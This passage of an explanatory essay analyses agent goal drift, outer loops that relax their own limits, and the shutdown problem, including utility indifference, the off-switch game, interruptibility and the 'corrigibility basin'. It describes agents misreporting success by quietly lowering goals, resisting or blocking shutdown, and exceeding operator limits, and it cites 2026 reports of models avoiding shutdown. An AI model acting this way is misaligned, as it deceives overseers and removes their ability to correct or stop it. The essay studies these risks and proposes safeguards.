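In 2025 Rauno Arike and colleagues tested agents that faced competing goals over long tasks. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, but every model drifted to some extent. Drift correlated with a growing tendency to repeat patterns in the context. This is consistent with the simulated share portfolio experiment described earlier, in which some models picked up drift from another model's first 30 steps.

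Wang and colleagues propose countering drift by having the harness repeat the original task every 20 to 50 steps, along with a list of which requirements the agent has met, not started or broken. They also recommend monitoring the agent's recent actions for signs that it is stuck, such as repeated edits that fail the same test. This needs only simple statistics on the action log. They say current systems lack such monitoring, which seems too strong, since the open-source coding agent OpenHands already checks for repeated actions. Their paper is a position paper with no experiments, so how much these measures would help is still unknown.

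### A loop that can move its own limits

Repeating the task is part of Agent Cybernetics, a broader proposal by Wang and colleagues that gives an agent two loops. A fast inner loop keeps the agent's state *x* within a region of acceptable states, Ω, for example by reminding the agent of the task. If the agent repeatedly leaves that region, a slow outer loop "restructures Ω itself".

Wang and colleagues credit this arrangement to Ashby's idea of ultrastability, but Ashby's outer loop works differently. When a magnet in his homeostat passes 45°, the machine changes its connections but not the 45° limit.

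Suppose the homeostat could move the limit instead. A magnet runs away and comes to rest against the physical stop at 60°. If the outer loop raises the limit to 70°, the magnet is back within the limit and the search ends, although the machine is just as unstable as before.

The agent copying customer records could do something similar. Suppose it must copy all 500 correctly, but 12 fail every time because their addresses are damaged. An outer loop like Ashby's would try other ways of copying those 12. A loop that can revise the goal might lower it to 488 records and report success.

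Sometimes the goal is wrong. The 12 records might belong to test accounts that the user would be happy to lose, and an agent that could never question its instructions would waste a lot of time on them. Wang and colleagues also want agents to distinguish goal revisions based on evidence from those that merely suit what the agent is already doing. The outer loop in their scheme can ask a person for clarification or, closer to Ashby's idea, break a goal into new sub-goals.

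After repeated failures, a coding agent may either reformulate its goal or refer the problem to a person. A research agent needs "explicit confirmation" before it adopts a new question, but Wang and colleagues don't specify who must confirm it.

This matters for safety because loosening a limit is often the easiest way to stop violating it. An outer loop that ends its search as soon as the violations stop will tend to accept looser limits, whether or not the agent's work has improved. Loosening the limits also removes the violations that would have alerted an operator to the problem. If an agent repeatedly breaks a spending cap or a ban on deleting backups, a person should step in rather than let the agent relax the limit.

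A safer version would let the agent change its methods and sub-goals freely, but store the user's requirements and the agent's permissions where the agent can't edit them. Wang and colleagues' rule for destructive commands already works roughly like this, because the agent needs a person's approval however confident it is. To be effective, the rule must also stop the agent from relabeling a "destructive" command as "recoverable". The agent copying records could still propose leaving out the 12 damaged ones, but the job would remain unfinished until the user agreed.

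## Whether a self-stabilising system resists human correction

An agent that can loosen its own limits may hide its failures. An agent that holds firmly to its limits has a different problem, because it may treat an operator's correction as one more disturbance to cancel. The argument that it will do so has five steps:

1. A regulator acts to cancel whatever moves its protected variable away from the set point.
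2. An operator's correction can move that variable. If an engineer switches off the controller of a water bath, the water cools.
3. A regulator that can predict the correction can act before it happens.
4. If one of its available actions would prevent the correction and cost less than the deviation, the regulator does better by its own measure when it takes that action.
5. A capable enough regulator will therefore tend to resist correction, even if nobody gave it the goal of staying switched on.

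In the discussion of bounded goals, the agent that gained by locking out the engineer was following these steps. The same reasoning applies to changes to the goal itself. If the engineer plans to lower the set temperature from 37° to 30°, an agent that still judges the future by the old setting predicts a lasting deviation of 7°.

### What the argument assumes

To resist being shut down, the regulator must be able to predict how the engineer's plan will affect the water temperature, and it must have an action that affects the engineer or the switch. A regulator that can only turn a heater up and down could not stop the engineer, however well it predicted the shutdown.

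The argument also depends on what the agent protects. An agent whose goal is to keep the water at whatever temperature the engineer currently wants loses nothing when the engineer changes the setting. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues more generally that staying switched on may help an agent with one goal but conflict with its goals as a whole, if they include respecting people's wishes. He adds that using the argument to predict an existential catastrophe requires showing that agents would resist shutdown even when continuing to run would cause one, although a catastrophe would also ruin many of their own goals. Predicting smaller harms requires much less, because an agent could keep a faulty machine running for another hour without putting any of its goals at risk.

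Ashby's homeostat reacts only after a magnet has passed the 45° limit. Its only possible response is to move its stepping switches, which don't affect the power supply or the limit itself.

A self-stabilising system does undo some corrections. When Ashby reversed a connection and the magnets became unstable, the machine cancelled his change, and it would have done the same if he had meant the change as an improvement. But he could always set the controls by hand, and the machine could not stop him. Language models may also undo changes without anticipating them, as when a steered model returns to its topic or, if elasticity is real, when further training moves a fine-tuned model back towards its earlier behaviour. This can be a nuisance to operators, but the system isn't acting against them.

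### Corrigibility and the shutdown button

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls a system corrigible if it cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it, despite a default incentive to resist. Such a system at least tolerates attempts to alter it or turn it off, and doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers. It ensures that they can still correct it after it modifies itself or builds new systems. It also tends to repair broken safety measures, such as a shutdown button, or at least reports the damage. Corrigibility is therefore compatible with self-repair, and even calls for it when the shutdown button breaks.

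The difficulty arises only when an agent can consider actions such as disabling the button or persuading people not to press it. A designer could penalise these actions, but Soares and colleagues object that the agent would still gain by staying on, so it would have a reason to look for methods that the designer's definition of "deception" or "blocking" doesn't cover. They compare such penalties to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns bread.

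Another idea is to reward the agent for shutting down, but the reward has to be exactly right. Suppose the agent expects 10 points if it keeps running and there is a 50% chance that somebody will press the shutdown button.

| Points for shutting down | Average if it leaves the button alone | What it gains by interfering |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4, by blocking the button |
| 10 | 10 | Nothing |
| 15 | 12.5 | 2.5, by making sure somebody presses it |

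If an agent earns more points for being shut down than for running, it might misbehave on purpose to get itself switched off. Setting both rewards at 15 points is only temporarily safe. If the agent discovers a way to earn 20 points by running, it gains 5 by blocking the shutdown button.

Utility indifference, a technique from Stuart Armstrong, solves this by recalculating the reward for every action *a*. If *U*ₙ is the agent's score for its normal task and *U*ₛ is its score for shutting down properly, then after a press it receives *U*ₛ plus

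$$f(a) = E[U_N \mid \text{no press};\, a] - E[U_S \mid \text{press};\, a]$$

The agent's expected total is now the same whether or not somebody presses the button, so it won't give up any of that total to change the chance of a press. If somebody does press it, the agent shuts down.

Unfortunately, the agent also becomes indifferent to whether its shutdown works. Suppose it is writing software for construction machinery, and a version that ignores the shutdown button is even slightly more convenient. The agent will choose that version, because *f* compensates it for any loss after the button is pressed.

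The agent can also benefit from choosing when the button is pressed. Suppose it will score 10 points if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails. If it only watches, its expected score is 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the agent's expected score without a press would be 10. After a press, it receives that same amount as compensation, so building the arm looks twice as good as watching. Soares and colleagues concluded that the shutdown problem remained unsolved.

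A more recent method makes agents indifferent to how long they run. Thorstad describes experiments by Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026), who trained agents to collect as many coins as possible in the time available but to choose at random between shorter and longer runs. He objects that such agents collect fewer coins. If an agent can collect 1 coin before it shuts down, or 10 if it presses a button that delays the shutdown, an ordinary agent collects 10, while an indifferent one chooses each option half the time and averages 5.5. This loss is wasteful if the delay is harmless, but reasonable if the delay would mean overriding an operator.

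### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that has an incentive to keep its off switch working. The robot tries to do what a person wants but is uncertain what that is, so it treats the person reaching for the switch as information about its goal. A thermostat would only counteract the person's effect on the water temperature.

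The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide. Suppose the action is worth +1 to the person with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4. The person knows which value it has, but decides wrongly with probability *e*.

| Robot's choice | If the action is good | If the action is bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act immediately | +1 | −1 | 0.2 |
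| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to the person | 1 − *e* | −*e* | 0.6 − *e* |

Deferring is better than acting as long as *e*, the probability that the person is wrong, is below 0.4. More generally, if the robot thinks the action is good with probability *p*, and *p* is above one half, acting is worth 2*p* − 1 and deferring is worth *p* − *e*. The robot should therefore defer when *e* is less than 1 − *p*, which means the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot is.

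So a confident robot defers less. If *p* is 0.95, it will no longer defer to somebody who makes the wrong decision 10% of the time. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) makes the same point about a robot that is too certain of what an irrational person wants. Sometimes the robot is right not to defer. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

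But the robot may be confident only because somebody programmed it badly. Suppose an error makes it 99.9% sure that a harmful action is good, and a person who is wrong 1% of the time tries to stop it. By Bayes' rule, the robot should still be 91% sure that the action is good, so it would rather carry on. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives scenarios in which errors in the reward function remove the incentive to obey a shutdown command. Soares and colleagues had raised a similar problem with an agent told to maximise people's internal satisfaction. The agent might be willing to learn which drugs satisfy people most, but it would resist attempts to stop it from drugging them.

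Designers can't reliably make a robot defer to a person by making it as uncertain as possible about what the person wants, because it would then be bad at choosing useful actions, and worse the more actions it had to choose from. The off-switch game also leaves out other ways the robot could learn what the person wants. If it had one, it might disable the switch first, use that source, and then decide for itself whether to stop. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the results to any pattern of beliefs and human error, but the robot's willingness to defer still depends on its beliefs and on how the person errs.

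#### Does being asked make a difference?

Elliott Thornley proved in 2024 that, under six assumptions, an agent will try to stop its shutdown button from being pressed if it expects a better result with the button unpressed. Thorstad replies that nobody has asked the agent in this proof to shut down. He argues that an urgent request would be evidence that carrying on could be disastrous, and that an agent that cares about people's wishes would have a further reason to comply. He compares such an agent to his dog, which would rather eat the disgusting things it finds on walks but drops them when told to.

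This is a good objection to treating the theorem as a prediction about every agent. But it helps only if the agent believes the request is well founded or cares what people want, and a designer who got the agent's goals wrong can't assume either.

### Learning from interruptions

An agent can learn to avoid its operators without understanding them. It may be enough that past interruptions reduced its reward.

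*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that learns to avoid human intervention. The robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying a box in from outside, which is the more important job. But it rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors. If we ignore the time the robot takes to go outside, these interruptions reduce the average reward for outdoor work to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay inside, even though the person only meant to keep it dry.

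Whether this happens depends on the learning rule. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods that estimate how much reward each action will lead to. After each step, they move the estimate towards these targets:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s', a'_{\text{taken}})$$

Here *r* is the reward for the step, *γ* is the discount factor, and *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) is the estimated value of taking action *a*′ in the next situation *s*′. For *a*′, Q-learning uses the action with the highest estimated value, while Sarsa uses the one the robot took.

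Suppose the robot is at the door and *γ* is 0.9. Going outside earns no reward, but once outside, carrying a box is worth 1 and stopping is worth 0. Q-learning values going outside at 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, even if a person then makes the robot stop. Sarsa includes the forced stops, so its estimate averages 0.45. This is less than the 0.6 for sorting boxes, so the Sarsa robot stays inside.

Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning eventually behaves as if nobody will interrupt it again. They modified Sarsa to do the same by having it learn from an action it would have chosen itself, instead of the one a person imposed. Both results require the agent to keep exploring, so interruptions can't be too frequent early in training. They proved a similar result for an idealised agent that can learn in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate.

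These results assume the designer has given the agent the right reward function. They show how to keep interruptions from distorting what the agent learns, but they don't help an operator who needs to correct the goal itself. An agent that assumes nobody will interrupt it also has no reason to prepare for interruptions, so it might start a job that is dangerous to leave half finished, even if its operators switch it off every night at 2 a.m. Orseau and Armstrong leave such scheduled interruptions to future work.

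"Safely Interruptible Agents" leaves open whether policy-search methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly, can also be made safe to interrupt. Developers mostly use these methods when they train language models by reinforcement learning, so the paper's proof for Q-learning offers little reassurance about those models.

### Could corrigibility stabilise itself?

Paul Christiano (2017), in a post also called *Corrigibility*, suggested that designers might not have to get corrigibility exactly right. An agent that only roughly understands what its overseer wants can still predict that the overseer would like it to understand better. It should therefore help people correct it, and build successors more corrigible than itself. If so, corrigibility would have a broad basin of attraction, and self-stabilisation would help the operators.

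Christiano describes an agent that acts on its overseer's short-term preferences, so it switches off simply because the overseer wants it to. He contrasts it with an agent that defers only because this serves its own long-term aims, which could become the overseer's adversary if those aims differed even slightly from the overseer's.

As a toy example, suppose each new version of an agent corrects half the errors of the previous one and adds 5 new ones. Starting from 30 errors, the next versions have 20, 15 and 12.5 errors, and the number approaches 10. Suppose also that an agent with more than 40 errors stops accepting correction. The designers then have a wide margin for mistakes, provided that no single change takes the agent past 40 errors.

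Christiano accepts that some small changes to an agent could push it out of the basin, and that corrigibility learned through training might fail in unfamiliar situations. He reports an objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the 2015 paper, that an AI might seem corrigible while less intelligent than people and then reconsider the principle when it becomes more capable. Christiano replies that corrigibility would shape how the agent reasons rather than being a rule it could reconsider. He also expects more capable agents to be better at predicting what their overseers would object to. But an agent that predicts an objection may not act on it. Yoshida and Man's uncoupled agents rarely shared food even when they could see a partner's hunger.

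*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* argues that testing will stop revealing errors while some remain. Its main analogy is a shipbuilder who can test a cargo ship only on a lake. The builder can find and fix leaks and poor balance there, but can't see whether the ship would survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. For that, the builder needs a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake. An AI that has spent years doing research and improving itself may also face conditions that its early tests didn't cover.

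In the toy example, this would be like the limit falling from 40 errors to 8. An agent that had settled at 10 would then be outside the basin, although nobody had changed the agent. Meyer's equation lost a stable state in much the same way when its parameter changed. Retraining could also hide the problem by removing the visible signs of an error but not its cause, much as GPT-4o's misalignment seemed to disappear until a prompt resembled its earlier training.

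In the comments on the post, some readers reply that the AI could warn people when it starts to notice a problem. One compares this to losing a religious belief, which often happens in stages and gives other people time to notice. The author agrees this is possible, but expects many such changes to be too quick or too messy to catch. The author also accepts that better tools for looking inside models would help somewhat, but predicts that the benefit would soon level off.

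Nobody in this debate has measured how wide the basin is. Researchers could measure it directly by making larger and larger changes to an agent until it stopped accepting correction. They could try this with a weak agent but not safely with a powerful one, and the result for the weak agent might not apply to its successors.

### What current models do

Thorstad reports that Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) found that some leading models avoided shutdown during a task, one of them occasionally despite very explicit instructions to allow it. In incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026, agents kept pursuing their tasks beyond the limits their operators intended.

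Unclear instructions could explain much of the shutdown result. The models had a task to finish and may not have understood that allowing the shutdown mattered more. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found that clearer instructions eliminated the behaviour in three leading models. Thorstad also notes that most of the resistance that remained under explicit instructions came from one of the thirteen models, and that the task involved no significant harm. The result is therefore weak evidence for a general drive towards self-preservation, but it still gives operators reason to worry, since they may not give perfectly clear instructions in an emergency.

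Alternatively, the models may have been protecting the task rather than themselves. If so, they should stop resisting once the task is finished, while a model protecting its own operation would continue. The 2026 incidents don't show which explanation is right either, because an agent can cross a boundary to complete its task without trying to resist correction.
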